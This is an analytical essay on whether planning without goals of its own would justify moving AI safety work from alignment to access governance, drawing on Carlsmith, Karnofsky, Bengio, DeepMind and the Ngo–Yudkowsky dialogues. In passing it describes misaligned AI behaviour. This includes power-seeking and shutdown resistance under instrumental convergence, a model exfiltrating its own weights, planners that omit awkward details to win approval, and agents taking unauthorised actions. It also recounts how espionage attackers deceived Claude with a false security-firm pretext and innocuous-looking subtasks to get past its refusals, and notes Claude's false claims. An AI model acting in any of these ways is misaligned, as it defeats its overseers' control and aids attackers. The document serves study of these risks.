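# Whether separable planning should shift safety effort from alignment to access governance

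## Planning, motivation and the two kinds of safety work

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning is the search for a series of actions that reaches a stated goal. Chess programs and delivery-routing software have done it for decades within narrow limits. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it, will now draft a plan for almost any goal a user can describe. AI risk researchers have long disagreed about whether a system that becomes very good at planning must also come to want particular outcomes. The dispute affects where safety work should go, because some of them argue that a planner with no wants of its own is dangerous mainly through the people who use it.

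*Planning capability* is the ability to search over courses of action, predict their results and pick those that reach a stated goal. *Outcome-seeking motivation* is a lasting disposition to bring about some state of the world, whether or not anyone has asked for it. Saying that a system "wants" something is shorthand for this disposition and doesn't imply that the system has feelings. *Separability* is the claim that a system can have strong planning capability without outcome-seeking motivation.

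### Producing a plan without wanting its result

The standard example is a route planner. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, describes how Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. The program's operation doesn't depend on anyone driving the route, so nothing in it would lead it to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky granted that a mathematician could fit a "utility function" (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the program's behaviour, as to any behaviour, but the program isn't driven by such a function.

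Karnofsky generalised the example by comparing two kinds of program. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A *tool* then reports the results to the user: the best action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well. An *agent* carries out the best action. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in most software, and Karnofsky saw no reason they could not do so in a far more capable system. He considered it a category error to describe the tool as wanting something.

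A language model is a harder case because nobody wrote its behaviour as a list of steps. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks one for a plan to take over the bottled-gas market in her city. The model might advise her to undercut the larger sellers for a winter, sign exclusive contracts with the depots and then buy the weakest rival. This may be quite a good plan, but the model need not have compared a future in which the firm wins with one in which it loses, preferred the first and chosen its words to bring it about. If she acts on the plan, the desire for the result is hers, and nothing more happens if she just closes the window.

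In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar case, a request for a business plan, to distinguish *agentic planning* from *planning-driven behaviour*. Agentic planning is the ability to search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them using criteria, and execute them. Behaviour is planning-driven if a process of this kind produced it on that particular occasion. A system that can plan may still produce a given output in some other way, just as a person who can plan a trip across a continent pulls a hand off a hot stove by reflex.

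The distinction is hard to apply from outside because it concerns what happens inside the system. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), does not count a system that merely generates plans as an agentic planner. It also allows that a text predictor might do something like agentic planning internally while composing an answer, and that the answers alone may not reveal this. One model could advise the gas seller by continuing the text as a competent consultant would, and another could arrive at identical advice by working out which words would move her to act.

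Planning-driven behaviour, in turn, does not imply outcome-seeking motivation. The 2021 report counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to select moves that lead to a win. It pursues nothing outside a game. An assistant that plans and carries out a week of programming work at a user's request could likewise have no aim beyond the task, or it could have one. Much of the difficulty about separability concerns systems like this assistant, and little of it concerns route planners.

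Measuring goal-directedness does not easily show whether a model has goals of its own. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It estimates a model's abilities from its results on sub-tasks, then scores its performance on the whole task on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is the best those abilities would allow. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore outscore a strong one that does not. This separates capability from its use, but because the experimenters assign the goal, a high score is evidence that a model applies its abilities to the goal it is given, not that it already had a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also warns about definitions based on behaviour alone.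 If cheese is out of a mouse's reach, a mouse that wanders at random looks no different from one that is trying to get the cheese.

Motivation matters to safety largely because of *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, protection of their goals from change, and more resources. An agent with a harmless-looking goal might therefore resist shutdown or gather power nobody meant it to have. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim about capable planners that holds under certain conditions.

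For a system to seek power, some part of its motivation has to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may gain nothing by breaking into other computers. The system must also prefer seeking power to its best alternative, after accounting for the chance of failure and any aversion it has to lying or stealing. Planning capability alone meets none of these conditions, so separability, if it holds, would remove much of the worry.

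### Three strengths of the separability claim

People who say that planning and motivation are separable may mean that a strong planner without outcome-seeking motivation is possible in principle, that ordinary training produces one, or that planning and motivation stay separate when developers and users turn the model into an agent.

**Possible in principle.** The route planner proves the point only for narrow tasks, and the argument is about general ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Karnofsky quotes, had replied that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it must choose what knowledge to acquire and pick out good answers from a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this reply vague and pointed to existing software that does a great deal of optimising in tool mode. Carlsmith's 2021 report partly agrees with Yudkowsky that prediction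 and question-answering might well benefit from plans about which data to attend to and which lines of reasoning to follow. However, planning what to calculate next is still different from having a lasting disposition to change the world.

One commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread about the tool proposal, raised a subtler difficulty. A planner has to predict what follows from each option, and the commenter asked whether it predicts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program prints the recommendation. If the program predicts what happens when it prints the recommendation, it selects its outputs for their effects on the reader. That makes it more like an agent, even though nobody programmed it to carry out actions.

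*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to close this gap. Its "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. The system would answer as if it did not exist or had no influence, to stop it from steering events through its forecasts. Its forecast of an election, for example, could not take account of the forecast's own effect on voters. The paper offers only a research plan, but it argues in detail that general, highly capable AI without goals is at least possible.

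**Produced by ordinary training.** The same proposal does not support this part of the claim, and arguably counts against it. Bengio and colleagues fix the training objective independently of interaction with the real world, and add further safeguards, because they think agency could otherwise emerge. They trace the danger to common training methods. In their view, imitating human text may give a system human tendencies such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success, may give it goals that the developer did not intend.

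Carlsmith's 2021 report gives three reasons why agentic planners might appear. The first, on which he puts most weight, is that they are useful. They may also be the most efficient way to build a broadly skilled system with available techniques, or they may arise as a by-product when developers optimise hard for something else. For example, a sufficiently sophisticated system that learns only to predict text might come to make and execute plans internally, and its designers might be unable to tell.

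The report also gives the best reason for caution about all this, because it points out that people have a poor record of inferring what machines need from how humans do a task. When Carlsmith wrote, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Training that punishes visible grabs for power may also instil habits of thought that steer a system away from them, even if its objectives are otherwise flawed. Theory alone therefore leaves this version of the claim open, and only evidence from trained systems can do much to settle it.

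**Survives use as an agent.** Commenters in the 2012 thread objected almost at once that people can use tools to build agents, and that demand for agents would not go away. Carlsmith's report shows how little the parts need to contribute. Imagine a company that automates the strategic work of its chief executive with four systems:

- one generates plans;
- one predicts what each plan would do to long-term earnings;
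- one predicts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical;
- one breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems.

None of them aims at earnings, but the assembly is designed to. This is not a remote possibility, since Carlsmith's later essays describe planning-driven behaviour as part of what developers already want when they build systems to run a company or complete a week-long project. He thinks existing AI agents show it at least in weak form.

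That does not by definition defeat separability. The automated executive pursues earnings because someone assembled it and gave it that objective, and it may stop when the assignment ends, as AlphaGo stops when the game does. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that optimises over unbounded time, but he does see demand for help over years, for instance with a company's growth or a retirement portfolio. Over a five-year assignment, it makes little practical difference whether a goal comes from the user or from the system's own disposition, because the agent has the same reasons to secure resources and avoid interruption while the assignment runs.

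Later sections cover which of these strengths the case for access governance needs. Each requires quite different evidence. A working route planner shows that planning without motivation is possible, but it is almost no evidence about a language model trained for months and then given a budget and a set of passwords.

### Motivational alignment and access governance

*Motivational alignment* is work that shapes or checks what an AI system is trying to do, so that it matches what its developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The alignment work it describes includes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs they could not judge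 well alone, and robust training, which aims to make a model behave as intended beyond the cases its trainers checked. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, supports both.

*Access governance* is the rules and technical measures that determine who can use, modify or hold a model. A developer may reserve a dangerous capability for vetted users, or restrict a customer whose requests repeatedly trigger the developer's monitoring. A developer may also protect the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds them can run and alter the model.

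Carlsmith's similar-looking pair of terms divides the field differently. His *motivation control* is close to motivational alignment, but his *option control* shapes the options open to an AI agent, for example by making an escape from its servers less likely to succeed, whereas access governance restricts people.

Shah and colleagues classify AI risks by what drives them, particularly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because different drivers call for different countermeasures.

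| Risk area | What happens | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm arises between many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

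A hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and that survive human scrutiny, is misaligned. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, has made a mistake. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should keep severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

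The misalignment row covers more than systems with aims of their own, despite the word "adversary". Shah and colleagues define "knowing" very broadly, so it includes a bias the model absorbed in training and harm it makes no attempt to hide. A system could therefore count as misaligned without any outcome-seeking motivation in the sense used here, and even the strongest form of separability would still leave some cases in that row.

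The areas also overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, which involves both misalignment and misuse. Some cases fit none of the rows neatly. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's wishes, so the definition would exclude a developer that deliberately used its own model to cause harm. Customer checks would not cover that developer either.

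## How the argument runs from separable planning to access control

Whether a planner can lack wants of its own is a question about machines. The view that safety effort should therefore move to access governance is about budgets and staff, and it takes several more steps to reach. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Planning capability and outcome-seeking motivation are separable.
2. Developers will build strong planners without outcome-seeking motivation, and nobody will add it afterwards.
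3. A planner of this kind serves whoever directs it.
4. Some of the people who direct it will use it to do great harm.
5. The next unit of effort prevents more harm if it goes to access governance than if it goes to motivational alignment.
6. Safety effort should therefore shift from motivational alignment to access governance.

In its weakest form, premise 1 is that such a planner is possible. Reasoning alone can settle this, because one sound design would be enough to show it. The other premises are mostly empirical, and some depend on separability much more than others.

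| Premise | What would settle it | Strength of separability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and motivation are separable | An argument or a design | Possible in principle |
| 2. Systems are built and kept that way | Evidence from trained models and from how firms deploy them | Produced by ordinary training, and survives use as an agent |
| 3. The planner serves whoever directs it | Tests of what models refuse, and of how easily users get round a refusal | Survives use as an agent |
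| 4. Some users will do great harm | Records of misuse, and trials of how much help a model gives | None |
| 5. Access work prevents more harm per unit of effort | Costs and results of both kinds of work | Depends on how much misalignment risk remains after premises 2 and 3 |

Premise 2 could come true in two ways. Ordinary training might happen to produce planners without outcome-seeking motivation, or developers might have to aim for such planners, as Bengio and colleagues propose to do with their Scientist AI. But research on keeping motives out of a model is work on what the model is trying to do, so it counts as motivational alignment. Someone who relies on that research can't also argue for putting alignment off.

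Premise 3 adds a claim to the first two. A system with no goals of its own can still follow rules about what it will not do. A route planner could reject routes into a military base without having any goal concerning who goes there. Developers train language models to refuse many requests, so a model helps a malicious user only if that user can get around the refusals, remove them, or ask for something they don't cover.

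Premise 5 is a claim about where additional spending would do more good, not about which danger is larger. Suppose misuse accounts for four-fifths of all expected harm. Spending another million dollars on customer checks would still be poor value if the people most likely to do the harm could download an equally good model elsewhere. Alignment research might then be a better use of the money, although it addresses the smaller danger. The comparison could also favor customer checks, and settling it would require figures on what each kind of work costs and achieves.

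### Access first, or merely more access

Step 6 can be read as a strong or a weak recommendation. The strong one is to deal with access first and leave alignment until later. The weak one is to spend more on access than developers and governments do now.

Accepting the strong recommendation requires a good deal of confidence in premises 2 and 3. If those premises were false, developers would find out when they already had very capable systems with aims of their own and few methods ready for dealing with them. Alignment research also takes years, so it would be hard to make up for a late start.

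The weak recommendation needs premises 4 and 5, plus some knowledge of how people now divide the effort. It could hold even if separability is completely false. Even if advanced planners do acquire lasting aims, criminals and hostile governments can misuse the models that exist in the meantime, and customer checks or better-protected weights might be worth the effort for that reason alone. Separability therefore matters to this argument mainly because it supports the idea that alignment can wait.

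### Intelligence without drives

The best-known statements that intelligence doesn't come with drives are from people who study the brain. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who develops theories of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, has held this view for many years. In a talk reported in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he told the audience that artificial intelligence isn't inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is.

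He explained his reasons more fully in the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. In his account, the neocortex learns a model of the world. The model is like a map, which people can use to solve problems but which has no intentions. He said the desire to live comes from DNA rather than learning, so a machine that copied only the neocortex would understand the world without caring whether it continued to exist. He compared worrying that it would develop goals to worrying that a computer might decide to add a register, a small memory unit, to its own processor.

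This supports premise 1, but Hawkins himself raised a difficulty with premise 2. He allowed that one could call such a machine useless until somebody gives it agency, desire or motivation. He said that to do anything, it needs a physical or virtual body and some idea of dangers and of things it shouldn't do. His example was his own car, which follows his controls until it is about to hit something and then brakes. He called the problem of building in such safeguards "very interesting", and a good part of it is alignment work as this report uses the term.

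His confidence also has a source that does not carry over to today's systems. Hawkins said he was sure because he understood the mechanism he was trying to build, and he thought most people who worry about AI lack that understanding. Developers of large language models can't claim the same, since training produces the mechanism and they have to study it afterwards. A neocortex copy that nobody has finished tells us little about a model that learned from human writing. (In 2014 Hawkins expected to finish reverse-engineering the cortex in less than five years.)

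His policy conclusions are fairly modest. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI is dangerous, like every other technology, and that he rejects only the idea of an AI system creating an existential risk by itself. He said society should keep building intelligent machines, learn to regulate them, watch constantly for bad actors, and never create a self-replicating system. The remark about bad actors points towards access governance, but he named no measure for keeping them out and didn't ask anyone to move effort away from alignment.

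The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, state the same position more briefly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence provides the means to a goal, never the goal itself. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun suggest that the link between intelligence and dominance seems natural to us because we are descended from violent primates. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

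This removes one way a machine might come to want power, but others remain. The article doesn't address those that Bengio and colleagues trace to ordinary training, or instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun think weaponisation, failures in life-critical applications, lost jobs and growing inequality deserve attention. For the economic risks, they mention retraining and new fiscal policies. They propose no rules on who may use or hold a model. Their worst case is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command. Governments would be giving the orders, and a developer's customer checks would hardly stop them. So Hawkins, Zador and LeCun all argue for premise 1 and say something in favour of premise 4, but none of them goes on to steps 5 and 6.

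### The case that misuse comes first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer yieldthought, comes closest to the full conclusion. It aims to show that people give alignment too much weight and too much money. The post appears on LessWrong's page for the *Future Fund Worldview Prize*. The Future Fund, a grant-making body, had estimated that if someone developed AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future through loss of control of AI. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%.

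The argument starts from the premise that AI progress is incremental and that each new capability soon spreads from one research group to everyone. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for instance, soon had an openly available counterpart in Stable Diffusion. Somewhere on the way to AGI there will therefore be a very capable but not quite superhuman system, called AGI-1 in the post. Unless the last stretch of progress is explosive, people will have time to use AGI-1 for harm, and some of them will. The post's hypothetical examples are a jilted man ordering a revenge attack on his former partner, terrorists picking out members of a minority, and a political party manipulating an election.

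The evidence for this argument is limited. DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people and pornography, and when Stable Diffusion came out, those were among the first things people made with it. This supports the claim that some users will do whatever a model allows. But it also somewhat weakens the case for access governance, because the limits on the hosted service worked only until a comparable open model appeared.

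Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives the deliberate misuse of AGI-1, and *m* the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe is then *s* × *m*. According to yieldthought, the fund's 15% makes sense only as an estimate of *m*, and *s* is more important and the better investment. A later comment puts the product at "well below 5%".

With *m* fixed at 15%, *s* would have to be below one in three to give that result, which is very pessimistic about misuse. But yieldthought has two further effects in mind. Solving misuse might make alignment easier and so reduce *m*, and misuse might prove so hard to handle that governments slow or stop AI research, as moratoriums slowed work on nuclear and biological weapons. None of the three effects has been estimated, so the 5% reflects yieldthought's attitude more than a calculation.

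Another weakness of the calculation is that the fund's 15% was already conditional on someone building AGI. If misuse of AGI-1 wrecked civilisation first, nobody would build AGI, so that case would not affect the estimate. Early catastrophes and research bans lower only the unconditional chance of a misalignment disaster. They can still be an excellent reason to work on misuse, but they do not show that the fund overestimated the danger from AGI if it arrives.

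The post's argument rests on timing, not separability, and includes no claim that a capable planner lacks motives. It is also vague about remedies, referring to people's legal, practical and social experience of restraining one another's use of firearms and of chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. Its conclusion is still a version of the strong one, that alignment matters but "alignment-first is the wrong order".

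### What the replies establish

The post also claims that a solution to commanded harm would almost certainly solve unintended harm too. One commenter replied that an AI that does no harm even when a cunning adversary commands it must meet two separate requirements. It must not do harm in pursuit of its own instrumental goals, whoever is in charge, and people with bad intentions must not be able to command it. Keeping such people away meets only the second requirement, because a model with a bad goal still has that goal when it runs only for vetted customers.

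The commenter seems right to me about access measures, but one version of the post's claim still holds. Suppose developers prevented commanded harm by training a model to refuse it so reliably that no adversary could persuade it to comply. Some of that reliability might well carry over to harm nobody commanded. But this would be a success for motivational alignment, so it would be a poor reason to move effort away from it.

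In reply, yieldthought broadly accepted the two requirements for an AGI that simply appeared ready-made, but argued that misuse becomes a problem before alignment does. On this view, alignment becomes a serious problem when people can no longer thoroughly check what an AI produces. Stable Diffusion might in theory be hiding hypnotic messages in its pictures to make everyone breed cats, but nobody worries about this because the model lacks that ability. People can already use it for harm, however. Humanity therefore has to solve the misuse problem in order to face the alignment problem at all.

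Another commenter objected to the words "at all", arguing that misuse of a system short of superintelligence could stop humanity from reaching the alignment problem only if the misuse were itself an existential catastrophe. The commenter didn't see how it would be. In reply, yieldthought asked the commenter to imagine someone who tells every new model, on release, to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and argued that this would surely become dangerous earlier than innocent instructions would. The commenter granted that it might, but expected the two dates to be extremely close together, so that preventing the deliberate attempt would leave little extra time to work on the control problem.

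The strong conclusion is that alignment can wait until access is governed. Only a misuse catastrophe that humanity might not survive, and that comes well before dangerous misalignment, would justify that order. Serious but survivable harm, such as a wave of fraud or an attack on a power grid, is a good reason to put more effort into access governance. It doesn't justify postponing alignment, because the alignment problem will arrive anyway and there will be less time left to solve it. One reader argued that wars fought with superintelligent AI could be catastrophic long before any AI started one. But that danger would come from governments and only after superintelligence exists, which is late for a problem that is supposed to come first.

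Two commenters in the discussion debated which of two buttons to press. The first would make every government strongly committed to cooperating on AGI but would not advance alignment research. The second would give whoever pressed it a working alignment program but leave human behaviour unchanged. One commenter preferred the first button because a company racing for profit would not have to install the program. The other preferred the second because it already includes a solution, though he gave the cooperative world a 95 to 99.9% chance of finding one. *Alignment is not all you need* also raises the first commenter's concern, warning that pressure to deploy first could prevent developers from implementing a known solution properly.

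That is a good argument for political work, but it supports access governance less than it may seem to. Customer checks and weight security control what outsiders can do with a model. They do not stop a developer from skipping alignment work to ship sooner, which only the developer, or a government with power over it, can correct.

### Misuse on the record

The post asked readers to cite it once news of people using AI to cause harm began to arrive. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations worldwide, and had broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data, while people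 stepped in for a handful of decisions.

This is good evidence for premise 4, since somebody did direct a capable planner to do harm. It qualifies premise 3, because the attackers used deception to get past Claude's refusals. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Claude also made false claims, for instance about login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

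The case provides evidence both for and against premise 5. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims, none of which it could have done if the group had been running a stolen or downloaded copy. But the group still obtained access and broke into several targets. This account also comes from Anthropic itself. The harm was real, but far below the existential scale that the strong conclusion requires.

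Many people expect misuse to reach that scale in biology. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a lot of people could now engineer a virus able to wipe out humanity, and that a terrorist would not need much money to do it. The best direct test of what language models add to this danger is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

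If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five. So few successes can't show that the models are harmless. A rough 95% interval calculated from those percentages runs from about nine percentage points worse with a language model to six points better, and the upper end would nearly double the completion rate. The group with language models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences weren't statistically clear. The trial does rule out a very large effect, such as turning most novices into competent virologists, but only for beginners using mid-2025 models. A trained biologist might gain more from the same help, or from a newer model.

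The post's prediction that misuse would come before harm from misalignment has held up quite well. People misused image generators almost at once, and three years later state-backed hackers had a model doing most of their work. There is less evidence for the long gap the post assumed between the two. The post predicted that misalignment wouldn't cause significant harm until full AGI, but AI agents were taking unauthorised actions in 2026, within a year of Anthropic's report on the hackers. Whatever caused those actions, a plan to finish with misuse before starting on alignment would have needed a much longer gap.

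## Why a planner without goals of its own can still cause harm

If separability holds, it removes the danger of a machine with goals its makers did not intend. But the machine's plans can still do damage, even when the people who carry them out mean well. Yudkowsky argued this at length in September 2021, in two typed conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far intelligence can be separated from goal pursuit, and then about whether a system that only writes plans would be safe. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of his replies as his main argument, because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions.

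### Ngo's case for intelligence with little agency

In Ngo's view, emotions and reward signals that evolution built into us drive human goal pursuit, and without them we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He pointed to two features of human history that made people more "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. Our ancestors had to run around surviving all day. They also inherited very little knowledge through their genes, so each child had to work out again what its parents already knew. Yudkowsky accepted both points.

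Because neural networks have a different history, Ngo inferred that a system trained mainly to predict the world would lack much of the machinery people use to act on their goals. A model that learned to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians and still have no goals about the world outside mathematics. He thought something similar could hold for science. Evolution shaped human brains far more for gaining power than for research, so a machine should reach Einstein's level at science well before it develops comparable skill at taking over the world. He also imagined an agent trained only on experiments lasting hours or days. It might interpret the data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training never required long-term memory.

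His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could handle a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason. Developers have since used a good deal of reinforcement learning to make language models reason better, so GPT-3 is weaker evidence about today's models, whose behavior has to be studied empirically.

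Yudkowsky instead thought GPT-3 lacked agency because it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns. He expected that really general intelligence would need deeper patterns that link understanding to action. Soares expected the same, but admitted that the shallow approach had already gone further than he'd predicted.

### Red cars and blue cars

When Ngo tried to separate solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, however the comments in the code describe it. That is true, but it is also true of a weather forecast, so it doesn't show much by itself. The effects become a serious concern when something selects the outputs for them, or when the outputs are so powerful that a small error does great damage.

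Yudkowsky next argued that the skill of finding a route to a difficult goal in engineering may be very close to the skill of outwitting people. He compared this to driving. A system trained to drive only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. The developer can try to make it refuse blue cars, but leaving them out of the training won't make it incapable of driving them. His main example was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint axes and scheming against rivals, and the resulting brains also enabled humans to build nuclear power plants.

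The blue car example shows only capability, since a driver who could handle a blue car need not want to drive one, and separability is about motivation. Yudkowsky accepted that the system might never drive one, but added that "if blue cars are fire, you sure are playing with that fire". His argument therefore leaves open the possibility of a planner without motives, but it counts against the hope that a planner built for one purpose will be useless for others.

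Yudkowsky and Ngo did not settle how close the skills are. Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know how an ability works tend to imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo answered that ignorance also makes people lump abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Yudkowsky said he'd had little success explaining the theory behind his confidence, so readers have his judgement but no demonstration.

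He conceded that a system might prove a hard theorem through wide memory and deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he doubted that this would be enough for what he calls a *pivotal act*, a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He expected humanity to have between three months and two years to take such a step once the first developers had AGI, so he judged every safe design by whether it was strong enough for that. His complaint that safe planners are too weak matters less to the case for access governance, because a system far too weak for a pivotal act could still be useful to a business or dangerous in the hands of a criminal.

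### A system that only writes plans

Ngo then proposed a planner that shows its plans to people but never carries them out, much like Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show. He saw no obvious safety gain in having a person retype a superintelligence's DNA sequences for molecular machines into an email to the laboratory instead of letting the system send them.

To set psychology aside, he described a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but if its operators' deaths would lead to more paperclips, it may emit outputs that kill them. He said the danger comes from the strength and effectiveness of the search, much more than from the details of how it works.

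Soares later restated the point as a claim about plans. Suppose a plan for founding a company succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, it must include ways to notice obstacles and get round them, perhaps even methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. The plan contains those methods no matter what kind of system wrote it. We also can't infer from its reliability whether its aim is good.

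Ngo still distinguished a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal, then works out what would reach the goal in that situation, from one that tries to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky granted that the first kind was a coherent thing to build and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". That is a substantial concession to separability in principle from a leading critic of the idea. But he doubted that ordinary training would produce such a system, and pointed out that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation. A plan that would kill its readers in an imagined world might also kill people who read it in the real one.

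### When the stated goal leaves something out

*Objective specification* means stating a planner's goal so that plans that meet the goal as stated are actually acceptable. It can fail even when nobody intends harm.

Imagine the manager of a city water company. Old lead pipes serve many of the city's homes, and the company tests the water at twelve taps. She asks a planner for the cheapest way to bring every reading under the legal limit. The planner therefore looks for the plan *p* with the lowest cost *C*(*p*) such that *r*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *L* at each tap *i* from 1 to 12, where *r*ᵢ is the lead reading and *L* is the limit. With invented figures, its search might find these options:

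| Plan | Cost | Tested taps under the limit | Effect on other homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every lead pipe | $160 million | 12 of 12 | Removes the lead pipes |
| Treat the whole supply so that pipes shed less lead | $9 million | 12 of 12 | Lowers exposure in most homes |
| Replace only the pipes that serve the tested taps | $150,000 | 12 of 12 | None |

The third plan scores highest because the formula leaves out the other homes. The planner has not deceived anyone, and it has no preference about lead. A more capable planner can make this worse. A weak planner limited to the standard remedies would have recommended treating the whole supply, while a stronger one also finds the loophole.

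The manager would pass an identity check, because she is who she claims to be, her employer is genuine and her purpose is lawful. A monitor for malicious requests would not flag her question, which is about meeting a safety standard. More thorough checks would not change the result, because the problem is in the wording of her request.

She could add a condition that protects the other homes, which would fix this failure but not the ones she hasn't thought of. A model could also follow what she meant, as a good engineer would. In a separate exchange with Yudkowsky in November 2021, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind strategy paper, observed that internet text already contains a lot of information about human values. They disagreed about how reassuring this was, but it is a fair reason to expect fewer crude failures than the formula suggests. Even so, a developer who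 trains a model to follow a user's meaning is doing motivational alignment, not access governance.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by Raemon, paraphrases a more alarming version of the argument from John Wentworth. In it, someone asks an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions and need not want anything, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines ranking all possible plans by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve gathering resources, and most ways of gathering resources are bad for people. He argues that this is because human values take far more information to specify than a general method for getting things done.

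A count of possible plans doesn't show which plans a trained model would produce. A model that learned from human writing starts with the kinds of plan people make, which are a tiny and unusual part of Wentworth's list. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions the usual arguments for scheming AI, raises a similar objection to counting the goals a model might have. It borrows Quintin Pope's parody of such arguments, which concludes that image generators must be secretly drawing llamas and erasing them before finishing the picture. Wentworth's argument is good evidence that a search guided only by the stated goal would be unsafe, but it doesn't show how closely a trained model resembles such a search.

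### When people cannot judge the plan

The water manager could read a one-page plan and spot the trick, but some plans are too complicated for that. In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky gave the example of megabytes of instructions for building molecular machines, which would direct small manipulators to lay trillions of atoms in place. He said no human could check what all those instructions were supposed to do.

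Training can also make plans harder to judge. If developers reward the plans that reviewers approve, they select for whatever wins approval, which may be a plan's quality or only its reassuring tone. Yudkowsky said that such a planner is still searching for a route to an outcome, in this case a person pressing "approve". A habit of leaving out awkward details could earn the same reward, even if the planner has no lasting wish to deceive.

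How much protection review gives depends on what share of the planner's proposals are bad. In Raemon's post, Wentworth says people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that perhaps half are reasonable. Suppose that is right, and that reviewers accept every good plan and catch 95% of the bad ones. They would approve 50 good plans and, on average, 2.5 bad ones, so about one approved plan in 21 would be bad. If only one of the 100 plans were good, the same reviewers would approve it along with about five bad ones, so about five in six approved plans would be bad.

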